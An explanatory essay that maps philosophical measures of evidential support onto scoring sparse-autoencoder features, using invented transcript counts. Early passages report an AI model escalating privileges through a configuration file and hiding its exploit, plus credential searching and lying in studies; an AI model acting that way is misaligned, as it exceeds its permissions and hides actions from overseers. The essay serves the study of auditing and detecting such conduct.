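# Measures of evidential support and what they imply for interpreting neural network features

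## Features, outputs and what it means for one to be evidence of the other

A measure of evidential support is a formula for how strongly one fact, the evidence, supports a claim, the hypothesis. Philosophers of science have developed many such formulas since the middle of the twentieth century, and many of them disagree with one another. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, make claims of the same form. They report that a pattern of internal activity "indicates" a concept or "supports" an output, usually with a score.

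A typical claim comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the language model Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's abilities and safety. In one episode, an early version of the model had to edit files it lacked permission to edit. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have by inserting the code into a configuration file, and it wrote the code to disable itself afterwards. While the model wrote the line that activated the exploit, "a feature representing concealed or deceptive actions" fired. Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

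Most readers will conclude that the feature indicates deception, which could mean that it activates when the text contains deception, that it predicts deception by the model, or that it helps cause that deception. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true of a feature while another is false.

### Features, activations and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each position in the list is a neuron. Single neurons are poor units of meaning because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a network represents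 more things than it has neurons, so it spreads each one over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and non-zero entries, so the SAE learns to represent each set of activations with only a few non-zero entries. Each entry stands for one direction in the model's activations, and "feature" here means that direction. A feature fires, or is active, when its entry is above zero or above a higher threshold that the researcher picks.

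No part of this training refers to deception. A person or another language model usually adds the label later, after reading the texts on which the feature fires most strongly.

An attribution score measures how much a feature contributed to a chosen output, such as the probability the model gives a particular next word. Researchers can calculate it by finding how fast the output changes as the feature's activity changes (the gradient), by removing the feature and running the model again, or by averaging the feature's contribution over many combinations of other features. Anthropic used gradients to pick out causally important features in some of its work on Mythos Preview.

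Audits have partly moved from SAEs to other tools. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic relied mainly on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept off the activations, and on a system that translates activations into short English descriptions. It tried to use SAEs to measure whether the model was aware of being graded, but could not. Anthropic used the translating system again in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. The ambiguity remains with these tools. The June card warns that a description shows that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

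### Three meanings of "indicates deception"

Suppose first that the claim is about what the feature responds to. Then the feature fires when the text the model is processing contains deception, no matter who is deceiving whom, so a con artist in a novel would be enough to activate it. Most feature labels support a claim of this kind at best, since they come from texts that activate the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared such labels with labels based on the feature's effect on the model's output. The labels based on activating texts were typically better at capturing what triggers a feature and generally worse at capturing its effect on the output.

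This reading is often a nuisance for an auditor. When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview during training, it flagged transcripts in which a worrying feature fired unusually strongly, grouped them, and discarded the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. The features had responded correctly in those cases, but they didn't help find misconduct by the model.

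The auditor wants to know about the model's own conduct, and so may mean that the feature predicts the output, with deceptive answers more common when it fires. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested SAE features on Google's Gemma-2-27B by training classifiers to spot lies from either the raw activations of one layer or the SAE features at that layer. On most of the datasets the features did as well as the raw activations or slightly worse, with some gains in a setting that involved pressure to do harm. So the features taken together keep most of the information about lying, but this doesn't establish whether any single feature with "deception" in its label carries much of it.

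Prediction and response are easy to confuse when the experimenter puts the concept into the prompt. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) told a model to answer either truthfully or deceptively and found features that were active almost exclusively under one instruction. The paper calls them "deception-associated". But the instruction to deceive was in the prompt, so a feature that only detected the instruction would show the same pattern.

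The strongest claim is that the feature helps to produce the output, so that changing the feature would change how often the model deceives. Researchers test this by steering, which means turning the feature up or down while the model runs and observing its behaviour. The effect may not match the feature's label. Anthropic studied an episode in which Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Turning the feature down made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Turning it up moderately also reduced the searching, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. The feature clearly affects the behaviour, but the assumption that turning it up makes the unsafe act more likely would be wrong for those moderate increases.

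*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports examples of all of these gaps. The team adapted a party game in which a player with a secret role does best by lying about it, and all 38 language models they tested lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate during most of the lies, and only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. In a Llama model, the lying continued when the team turned deception-related features down as far as possible, and also when they turned features up. By contrast, a feature for bananas gave them good control over mentions of bananas.

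Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, and the two halves of the result are less independent than they look. If the Llama features were as inactive as the Gemma ones, turning them down could not have had any effect. The labels may also have been bad, with other features responsible for the outputs.

In a second experiment, the same team worked from outputs to features. They gave models 149 prompts about insider trading and looked for the features that best separated prompts on which the model made the illegal trade from prompts on which it refused. The top features had labels like "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", none of them about dishonesty. The answers came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but the labelled features apparently belonged to one with 8 billion. If so, those features tracked an output they could not have helped produce.

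Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, some decoder can recover information about the feature's value from the activations. Near the top, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. They note that a feature can be described well in words even if the network doesn't use it.

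### Evidence, hypothesis and the set of cases

Let e be the evidence, here usually "the feature is active", and let h be the hypothesis. For a claim about response, h is "the concept is present in the text". For a claim about prediction, h is "the output occurs". A claim about production concerns what would happen under an intervention, so it needs more than a choice of h. The prior, P(h), is the probability of h before taking e into account. The posterior, P(h|e), is the probability of h given e.

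Philosophers often treat these probabilities as a rational person's degrees of belief. Hájek and Joyce stress in their survey of the field, *Confirmation*, that a claim of support always holds relative to some probability function, which encodes the background information. In interpretability, a stated set of prompts or transcripts determines this function, because the probabilities are frequencies over that set. P(h) is the share of all cases in the set in which h is true, and P(h|e) is the share among only the cases in which the feature fired.

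A feature therefore has no prior or posterior of its own. We can illustrate this by counting the results in two collections of transcripts for an invented feature that fires in 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1.8% of honest ones.

| | Transcripts from ordinary use | Test set, half of it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Deceptive transcripts | 20 | 1,000 |
| Deceptive, and the feature fires | 18 | 900 |
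| Honest, and the feature fires | 180 | 18 |
| Prior P(h) | 0.2% | 50% |
| Posterior P(h\|e) | 9% | 98% |

The feature distinguishes deceptive transcripts from honest ones equally well in both columns. A researcher could truthfully report that 98% of the flagged transcripts in the test set were deceptive, but in ordinary use ten out of eleven flags from the same feature will be false alarms.

Real cases are usually harder to interpret than this, because the firing rates also change with the set. The LessWrong post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* examined a model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive. The 43 features differed between answers that concealed something and answers that confessed it, even after a correction for the large number of features tested, but only when the author measured the model's answers in isolation. The difference disappeared when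 averaged over the whole conversation. Choosing a set of cases therefore includes deciding whether one case is a token, an answer or a full transcript.

A threshold can depend on a further set of transcripts. Anthropic's monitoring flagged a transcript when a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. About 1% of the calibration transcripts will reach such a threshold whatever they contain, so how strongly a flag counts as evidence depends on what was in the calibration set.

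### A high probability and a raised probability

The first column of the table shows that deception is still improbable (9%) when the feature fires. Is the firing evidence of deception?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) uses a medical example to distinguish two conceptions of evidential support. A patient tests positive for a very rare disease. The result makes the disease more probable than it was, but the probability may still be quite low, because healthy people vastly outnumber sick ones and a few healthy people test positive by mistake. On the first conception, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called firmness, evidence e supports a hypothesis h when the posterior probability, P(h|e), is high, typically above one half. By that standard, the positive test does not support the hypothesis that the patient has the disease. It does on the second conception,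 relevance, which requires only that the evidence raise the hypothesis's probability, so that P(h|e) is greater than P(h). Hájek and Joyce make the same distinction between absolute and incremental confirmation, using an AIDS test as their example.

The invented feature behaves like the test. In ordinary use, its firing raises the probability of deception about forty-five times, from 0.2% to 9%, but honesty remains much more likely, falling only from 99.8% to 91%. An auditor deciding whether to accuse the model in a particular transcript needs the posterior. Someone who wants to know which features are related to deception needs to compare the posterior with the probability before the feature fired, because in a collection where almost every transcript is honest, even a feature that fires at random has a posterior for honesty near 100%.

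Carnap argued that Carl Hempel, his fellow pioneer in the modern study of confirmation, had confused these two ideas. In 1969 the philosopher Wesley Salmon called the distinction "extremely fundamental" and noted that it is sometimes overlooked. Using the word "indicates" also makes it easy to overlook.

One consequence of relevance is that the same evidence can support hypotheses that exclude each other. In the encyclopedia's example, antibiotics fail to cure an infection, which counts against bacteria and so lends some support to each of several rival viral diagnoses. Similarly, when a deception feature fires, this can raise both the probability that the model is deceiving its user and the probability that it is innocently writing a story about a liar. Firmness does not allow this, because two incompatible hypotheses cannot both be more likely than not.

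If a feature's firing raises the probability of deception in a set of cases, its silence must lower that probability in the same set. In the first column, deception falls from 0.2% to about 0.02% in transcripts where the feature is silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who objected to forensic experts who treated a child's report of abuse as a sign of guilt and would have treated a denial as a sign of guilt too. An auditor makes the same mistake by treating a feature's firing as a sign of deception and its silence as a sign that the model is hiding something.

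### How much support?

Researchers usually need to know how much a feature raises the probability of an output. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, many of which will raise the probability of a given output, and the researcher wants the ones that raise it most. Suppose that one feature raises the probability of a deceptive answer from 1% to 10%, and another, on a different set of prompts, raises it from 50% to 80%. The second feature adds more percentage points (30 against 9), but the first multiplies the probability by a larger factor (10 against 1.6). Both calculations are correct, but they rank the two features in opposite orders.

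Philosophers came to this problem through science. No number of telescope sightings logically entails the law of gravitation, and David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that many rival hypotheses usually remain compatible with everything observed. To say that observations support theories, philosophers therefore needed an account of support weaker than proof. It also had to allow for degrees, because scientists constantly judge one piece of evidence to be stronger than another. Philosophers can use probability to define many such measures, and Hájek and Joyce describe three reactions to having so many. Some philosophers look for conditions that any acceptable measure must satisfy and try to show that only one does. Others give up on finding a single correct measure and assert only what holds under every reasonable one. Joyce himself holds that the measures capture different, complementary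 kinds of support and so do not compete.

Someone who ranks features by a score can take any of the three positions. How much of the ranking is a fact about the network, and how much comes from the score's formula, depends on which position is right and for which claims.

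## The measures of support and their names in machine learning

If a feature is either active or inactive and a behaviour is either present or absent, a researcher can calculate how strongly the feature supports the behaviour from four counts. The counts below are for an invented feature in 10,000 transcripts.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 80 | 100 | 180 |
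| Feature silent | 20 | 9,800 | 9,820 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The prior, P(h), is the base rate of the behaviour, 1%. The behaviour occurs in 80 of the 180 transcripts where the feature fires, so the posterior, P(h|e), is 44.4%. It occurs in about 0.2% of the transcripts where the feature does not fire, which is P(h|not-e). The feature fires in 80% of the transcripts with the behaviour, P(e|h), in 1.01% of those without it, P(e|not-h), and in 1.8% of all transcripts, P(e).

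### Eight ways to compare the counts

The difference measure, D, is the posterior minus the prior. Carnap proposed it in 1950. In the table, the feature's firing raises the probability of the behaviour by 43.4 percentage points, so D is 0.434.

The log-ratio measure, R, is the logarithm of P(h|e)/P(h). The economist John Maynard Keynes used the plain ratio in 1921, and the philosopher Peter Milne defended the logarithm in 1996. The ratio here is 44.4, and its logarithm to base 2 is 5.47. Taking the logarithm changes the value for irrelevant evidence from 1 to 0 but does not change any ranking. Philosophers call two measures ordinally equivalent when they always rank pairs of evidence and hypothesis in the same order, and they usually treat such measures as the same.

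The relative distance measure, Z, is D divided by the largest possible change in the probability. A probability of 1% can rise by at most 99 points, so Z is 43.4/99, or 0.439. When the evidence lowers the probability, the divisor is the prior instead, because a probability can't fall below zero. *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) derives Z from seven existing measures, including D and a version of R. It divides each measure by the size of the value it would have if the evidence proved the hypothesis, or refuted it when the evidence was unfavourable. All seven then give the same formula, which is Z.

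S is P(h|e) minus P(h|not-e), so it compares the transcripts where the feature fires with those where it does not. Here it is 0.442. In *Measuring Confirmation*, the philosopher David Christensen (1999) was looking for a measure that, unlike D, would not shrink toward zero as the evidence became nearly certain. Since D equals S multiplied by P(not-e), a feature that fires in 99% of transcripts can't have a D above one percentage point, even if it fires exactly when the behaviour occurs, in which case S is 1.

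The philosopher Robert Nozick's measure N, from 1981, is the feature's firing rate when h is true minus its firing rate when h is false, or P(e|h) - P(e|not-h), which is 0.790 in the table. Mortimer's M, from 1988, subtracts the feature's overall firing rate instead, so it is P(e|h) - P(e), or 0.782.

The log-likelihood-ratio measure, L, is the logarithm of the ratio of the two firing rates whose difference is N. The feature is 79.2 times as likely to fire when the behaviour is present as when it is absent, so L is 6.31 in base 2. The statistician I. J. Good championed this measure from 1950 and called it the weight of evidence. In 1952, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published a version that runs from −1 to 1 and is ordinally equivalent to L.

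Carnap also defined C, which is P(h and e) minus P(h)P(e). If the feature and the behaviour were unrelated, we would expect 1.8 of the 100 transcripts with the behaviour to contain the feature. Instead, 80 do, which is 78.2 more than expected. Dividing this excess by the 10,000 transcripts gives a C of 0.0078.

These numbers have no common scale, so they can be compared only within one measure. An L of 6.31, for example, can't be called stronger or weaker support than an N of 0.790. Christensen compares this to asking how much an interest group supports a political candidate. The answer could be the number of dollars it gives, the share of the candidate's funds that it provides, or how badly the candidate would miss the money. He doubts that the question has a single clear meaning.

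D, Z and S are almost equal in this example, as are N and M, but only because both the behaviour and the firing are rare. The measures' values diverge when either becomes common.

### The same formulas under other names

Most of these measures are also in use in machine learning and medical statistics, under names that hide the connection.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example | Equivalent elsewhere |
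|---|---|---|---|
| D | P(h\|e) − P(h) | 0.434 | Precision minus base rate |
| R | log of P(h\|e)/P(h) | 5.47 | Pointwise mutual information; log lift |
| L | log of P(e\|h)/P(e\|not-h) | 6.31 | Weight of evidence; log of the diagnostic likelihood ratio |
| Z | D/(1 − P(h)) if D is positive, D/P(h) if negative | 0.439 | Certainty factor, in early medical expert systems |
| S | P(h\|e) − P(h\|not-e) | 0.442 | Markedness; DeltaP in psychology |
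| N | P(e\|h) − P(e\|not-h) | 0.790 | True-positive rate minus false-positive rate; Youden's index J; informedness |
| M | P(e\|h) − P(e) | 0.782 | Recall minus firing rate |
| C | P(h and e) − P(h)P(e) | 0.0078 | Covariance |

Pointwise mutual information is a standard score for how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. To see that it is R, replace P(h|e) with its definition, P(h and e)/P(e). The ratio inside R then becomes

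P(h and e) / [P(h)P(e)],

which is how often the two occur together divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. In the example, this is 0.008/0.00018, or 44.4 again. Swapping e and h leaves the formula unchanged, so by this measure the behaviour supports the claim that the feature is active exactly as strongly as the feature's activity supports the behaviour. C has the same symmetry. D does not, and swapping e and h in D gives M.

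S and N are also mirror images, and together they give the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, which machine learning researchers know as the Matthews correlation coefficient. The derivation starts by writing S in terms of joint probabilities:

S = P(h and e)/P(e) − [P(h) − P(h and e)]/P(not-e).

Put both terms over the common denominator P(e)P(not-e). The numerator becomes P(h and e)P(not-e) + P(h and e)P(e) − P(h)P(e). Since P(e) and P(not-e) add up to 1, this is just P(h and e) − P(h)P(e), which is C. So

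S = C / [P(e)P(not-e)], and by the same steps with e and h swapped, N = C / [P(h)P(not-h)].

A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two variables' standard deviations. A yes-or-no variable that is true with probability p has a standard deviation equal to the square root of p(1 − p), so phi is C divided by the square root of P(e)P(not-e)P(h)P(not-h). Multiplying S by N gives phi squared, so phi is the geometric mean of S and N, with a minus sign when both are negative. In the example, phi is the square root of 0.442 × 0.790, which is 0.591.

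S is also the slope of the best-fitting line for predicting the behaviour from the feature, and N is the slope for predicting the feature from the behaviour (Powers 2020, *Evaluation*). Powers coined "informedness" for N with a gambler in mind. N is the edge a bettor has over someone guessing when the bookmaker's odds are fair.

Recent work uses N under its medical name, Youden's index. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing language models that judge other models' behaviour. When a judge is used to compare how often two models misbehave, the difference between the reported rates is the true difference multiplied by N, so a judge with a low N makes different models look alike. The feature in the example would work quite well for this comparison. If the behaviour rose from 1% to 2% of transcripts, the share of transcripts in which the feature fires would rise by 0.79 percentage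 points. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) used the index to set a detection threshold, partly because random guessing scores zero on it whatever the ratio of positive to negative examples.

### Why precision, recall and F1 are not measures of support

Crupi and colleagues require a confirmation measure to be positive when the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis, negative when the evidence lowers it, and zero when the evidence leaves it unchanged. Brössel, in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, allows a neutral value other than zero if it is the same in every case. All eight measures in the table satisfy both requirements.

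Precision, recall and F1, three of the most common scores for classifiers, satisfy neither. Precision is P(h|e), the share of firings that are correct, and recall is P(e|h), the share of cases of the behaviour in which the feature fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The feature in the example has a precision of 44%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 57%.

Compare it with features that fire at random, with no connection to the behaviour. All eight measures are then zero, apart from sampling error.

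| Base rate of the behaviour | Share of transcripts in which the random feature fires | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 64% |

The last random feature scores higher than the informative one on precision, recall and F1. When e and h are independent, P(h|e) equals P(h), so an irrelevant feature's precision is the base rate of h in the chosen dataset. Its recall is its firing rate, which the researcher can raise by lowering the threshold. F1 depends on both, so no single F1 value indicates that a feature is irrelevant.

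A feature can score well on F1 even when its firing is evidence against the behaviour. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 transcripts contain the behaviour, and a feature fires in 9,000 of the 10,000, including 4,400 that contain the behaviour. The feature's firing lowers the probability of the behaviour from 50% to 48.9%, but its F1 is 63%.

Powers complains that researchers who work with language often rely on these scores and so reward bad systems. For example, a program that can't recognise "water" as a verb and labels every occurrence as a noun improves its recall for nouns, and therefore its F1. One reason is that neither precision nor recall uses the number of true negatives, here the 9,800 transcripts in which the feature doesn't fire and the behaviour doesn't occur. Accuracy does use them, but it has no fixed neutral value either. The feature in the example classifies 98.8% of transcripts correctly,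 while a detector that never fires would classify 99% correctly.

Precision is still worth reporting, because it is the posterior. Subtracting the base rate from precision gives D, a measure of support, just as subtracting the firing rate from recall gives M. Precision, recall and the base rate are normally enough to recover the proportions in all four cells of the table, and therefore all eight measures. When we can't recover them, it is usually because the base rate is missing.

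Researchers who study how SAE features fire together must also choose a measure, but they compare a feature with another feature instead of with a behaviour. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) defines five scores for this purpose, one of which is phi. The Dice score is the same as F1, and the Jaccard similarity always ranks pairs in the same order as Dice. The simple matching coefficient is the same as accuracy. The overlap coefficient divides the number of joint firings by the number of firings of the rarer feature. Only phi has a fixed value for unrelated features. With the overlap coefficient, for example, a feature that fires almost everywhere will score close to 1 with nearly every other feature, including unrelated ones.

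*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which presents a toolkit for exploring text collections, looks for pairs of SAE features that have dissimilar labels but occur in the same documents, since such pairs may reveal something unexpected about the collection. The paper considers two scores. The first, "conditional occurrence", is the larger of P(i|j) and P(j|i) for features i and j, which is the same as the overlap coefficient. The second, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), divides R by the highest value it could have for two features that occur together that often. More pairs had high conditional occurrence than high NPMI, which made it harder to choose a threshold, so the paper mainly uses NPMI. Features that are active in most documents would produce this excess of high scores, although the paper does not give that explanation.

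### Weight of evidence in the explanation of classifiers

Researchers were choosing between D, R and L to explain models well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In that older work, a "feature" is usually an input to the model, such as a patient's age, and researchers try to determine how much each input contributed to a prediction.

*Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, published by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko in 2008, presents an influential method that compares a model's probability for a class when the value of an input is known with its probability when that value is unknown. The paper gives three ways to express the change. The "information difference" subtracts the logarithms of the two probabilities, the "weight of evidence" subtracts the logarithms of the odds, and the third measure subtracts the probabilities themselves. These are R, L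 and D respectively, applied to the model's probabilities instead of to frequencies in a set of transcripts. If learning a patient's age moves the model's probability for a diagnosis from 90% to 99%, the probability difference is 0.09 and the information difference is 0.14 bits. The weight of evidence is 3.46 bits, because the odds go from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1.

That description of L in terms of odds looks different from its definition in terms of firing rates, but Bayes' theorem makes them the same:

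log of P(h|e)/P(not-h|e) = log of P(h)/P(not-h) + log of P(e|h)/P(e|not-h).

The left side is the log odds after the evidence. The first term on the right is the log odds before it, and the last term is L. In the table of 10,000 transcripts, the odds rise from 1:99 to 80:100, a factor of 79.2, which equals the ratio of the firing rates.

Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, argued for this measure over the usual attribution scores because it suits how people explain things. (The statistician David Spiegelhalter had recommended it in a conference lecture the year before.) People usually explain why one thing happened instead of another, and L can compare two hypotheses directly if h' replaces not-h in the formula. A doctor can then compare flu with a cold instead of with everything else. People also build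 explanations from small parts, and weights of evidence can be added together as long as each new weight takes the earlier evidence into account. People are also bad at reasoning with base rates. In a well-known study of breast cancer diagnosis, most of the doctors gave probabilities about ten times too high. The equation above keeps the base rate in its own term, so an explanation can show it separately from the evidence.

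The team demonstrated this on a classifier for breast tumours. For one tumour, the base rate, the radius and the area all counted slightly against cancer, but the model predicted cancer because the concavity and compactness of the cells counted strongly in favour. That classifier calculates P(e|h) to make its predictions. Most classifiers, including neural networks, do not, so the team had to train a second model to estimate it before they could explain a network that recognises handwritten digits. Errors in the second model can make the resulting weights of evidence wrong, even when the network is simple to explain. A feature that is only on or off avoids most of this difficulty, because its firing rates can be found by counting.

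A later, longer paper, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021), gives a procedure for cases with many possible answers. It rules out the alternatives in stages, for example by first explaining why a disease is viral and not bacterial, and then which virus it is. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet investigated weight of evidence for interpretability, but Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had offered it as an option thirteen years earlier.

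The proposal did not displace other attribution scores. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, know of only a few works in explainable AI that use the measure. Several of these present tools that lay out the evidence for and against each option and leave the decision to a person. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) does this for images, using skin cancer diagnosis as its example, and *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) does it for inferring an agent's goal from its actions so far. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) also adds up the weights for each hypothesis and picks the largest total. The paper acknowledges that this works only when the hypotheses start out equally probable. Otherwise, the prior log odds must be added to the sum.

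Conti and colleagues apply the weight of evidence to explanations themselves. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring inputs, use random sampling, so their answers can differ between runs. Conti and colleagues run a method many times on one prediction and test the hypothesis that a particular set of inputs is the relevant one. The posterior is the share of runs that select this set, and the prior is one half raised to the number of inputs in the set. If the set comes from the method's own average scores, the weight of evidence grows without limit as the runs approach full agreement. It therefore measures consistency, and a method that gave the same wrong answer every time would get the highest possible score. Checking whether the answer is right requires a set from an outside source, such as expert knowledge.

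The prior also affects the result, which Good's measure was supposed to prevent. Suppose that 90 of 100 runs agree, so that the posterior odds are 9 to 1. For a set of one input, the prior odds are even, so the odds have grown by a factor of 9. For a set of three, the prior probability is one in eight, so the odds have grown by a factor of 63. The runs agree equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed prior. The team says that other priors are possible, but the weights would depend on which one a researcher picks.

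Weight of evidence has also been used to measure how language models update their probability estimates. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives a model a hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain type of cell, and then shows it findings from earlier studies one at a time. After each finding, the model estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true, and the change in its log odds is the weight it gave to that finding. A move from 10% to 50% and a move from 50% to 90% represent the same weight because both multiply the odds by nine. The benchmark can therefore compare models that started with different probabilities.

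## When the measures rank features differently

An auditor with room for ten features in a report will rank the candidates by some score and keep the top ten. Switching from one of the eight measures to another might change which features readers learn about, although taking the logarithm of every score would not.

Two ordinally equivalent measures, such as L and Kemeny and Oppenheim's version of it, always rank features in the same order. But Crupi and colleagues note that no two of the eight measures are ordinally equivalent, so rescaling can't reconcile them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that measures that aren't ordinally equivalent imply opposite judgements about some cases.

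### Fitelson's seven arguments

In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, the philosopher Branden Fitelson (1999) checked seven well-known arguments about evidence with the measures D, R, L and C. Every argument worked with some of the measures and failed with others. Fitelson called the arguments enthymemes, meaning arguments with an unstated premise, because each one depended on a choice of measure that had not been made explicit. He called the general difficulty the problem of measure sensitivity.

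One argument concerns irrelevant conjunctions. If a theory predicts an observation, the observation supports the theory, but it also supports the theory combined with any unrelated claim. The philosopher Clark Glymour complained that a result in physics would then support the claim that quantum mechanics is true and a church president is infallible. John Earman replied that this is tolerable as long as the conjunction gets less support than the theory alone.

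Whether it does depends on the measure. If h entails e, then P(h|e) is P(h)/P(e), so

D = P(h) × [1/P(e) − 1].

The conjunction is less probable than the theory, so its D is lower, as Earman wanted. But the ratio R = P(h|e)/P(h) is then 1/P(e), which does not depend on h. The theory and the conjunction therefore get the same support when it is measured by R, and Earman's reply fails for that measure.

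The same thing can happen with feature labels. Suppose a feature fires in every deceptive transcript. It then also fires in every deceptive transcript written on a Tuesday, so R is as high for the label "deception on Tuesdays" as for "deception".

Two more arguments concern paradoxes. In the grue paradox, "grue" means green if observed before some future date and blue otherwise, so every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". In the ravens paradox, a white shoe seems to support "all ravens are black", because it is a non-black thing that is not a raven. The usual Bayesian reply is that a black raven supports the claim much more. The table shows which property four of the arguments each require of a measure, and which measures have it.

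| Argument | What the measure must do | D | R | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant conjunction (Earman) | Give less support when an unrelated claim is added | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Irrelevant conjunction (Rosenkrantz) | Reduce support in proportion to the added claim's probability | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Grue | If two hypotheses both entail the evidence, give more support to the one with the higher prior | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
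| Ravens (Horwich) | For one hypothesis, give more support when the posterior is higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

D makes all seven arguments valid. But Fitelson found no compelling reason in the literature to prefer D to L, so he could not conclude that D was correct. Brössel later compiled a different list of arguments, and no single measure makes all of them valid.

An author can address Fitelson's problem by using only arguments that work under every reasonable measure, or by saying which measure an argument needs and justifying that measure. Someone who claims that one feature supports an output more strongly than another has the same two options. Some of these claims hold under all eight measures, and simple algebra is enough to identify them.

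### Ranking features for one output

An auditor usually wants the features that best indicate one behaviour in one set of transcripts. The base rate, P(h), is then the same for every feature. Call it p. Features can differ in their firing rate, q = P(e), and in their precision, x = P(h|e). Four of the measures become:

D = x − p

R = log(x/p)

Z = (x − p)/(1 − p), or (x − p)/p when x is below p

L = log[x/(1 − x)] − log[p/(1 − p)]

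None of these formulas contains the firing rate q, and each value rises whenever x rises, so D, R, L, Z and precision all rank the features identically. For this task, a researcher doesn't need to choose between pointwise mutual information and the weight of evidence.

The other measures do depend on the firing rate. The feature and the behaviour occur together in a share qx of the transcripts, so

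C = qx − pq = q(x − p).

M is C/p, and N is C/[p(1 − p)]. Since p is fixed, C, M and N also rank features identically to one another. They rank by the rise in probability multiplied by how often the feature fires, so if two features raise the probability equally, the one that fires more often ranks higher.

S lies between the groups. It equals (x − p)/(1 − q), which is close to D when a feature rarely fires. S exceeds D by p − P(h|not-e), which is between 0 and p for a feature that raises the probability of the behaviour. So S and D can rank two such features differently only if their precisions differ by less than the base rate. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, the precisions must be within one percentage point of each other. With a base rate of 30%, they can be further apart. For example, a feature with a precision of 60% that fires in 1% of transcripts has an S of 0.30, while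 one with a precision of 58% that fires in 20% has an S of 0.35, so S ranks the second feature higher despite its lower precision.

The next table shows how much the groups of measures can disagree. Feature B is the invented feature from the previous section, which fires in 180 of 10,000 transcripts, including 80 of the 100 bad ones. Feature A fires in only 12 transcripts, 10 of them bad.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Higher |
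|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 83.3% | 44.4% | A |
| Recall | 10% | 80% | B |
| D | 0.823 | 0.434 | A |
| R | 6.38 | 5.47 | A |
| L | 8.95 | 6.31 | A |
| Z | 0.832 | 0.439 | A |
| S | 0.824 | 0.442 | A |
| N | 0.100 | 0.790 | B |
| M | 0.099 | 0.782 | B |
| C | 0.0010 | 0.0078 | B |

The likelihood ratios inside L are 495 for A and 79 for B. A raises the probability of bad behaviour almost twice as much as B (82 percentage points against 43), but B fires fifteen times as often. A would have to fire in 95 transcripts at its present precision to match B on C, M and N. The phi coefficient is also higher for B (0.59 against 0.29).

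An auditor who reads every transcript that A flags will read 12, nearly all of them bad, and miss 90 bad ones. With B, the auditor will read 180, find 80 bad ones and miss 20. A is better for someone who needs a trustworthy sign of misconduct in a particular transcript, and B is better for finding most of the misconduct. If a report calls either one "the strongest feature" without naming the measure, readers can't tell which of these uses it suits.

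D, R, L, Z and S can favor precision to an extreme. They would rank a feature that fired only once, in a bad transcript, above both A and B, even though a single firing is very little data. C, M and N would rank it below both.

Philosophers have mostly favored precision here. The ravens argument depends on the rule that support for a fixed hypothesis should rise with its posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rule "a veritable cornerstone of probabilistic confirmation", and Brössel notes that accepting it would disqualify C, M, N and S. But the rule was designed for judging how well evidence supports a theory, and an auditor choosing a detector also cares how often the evidence will occur.

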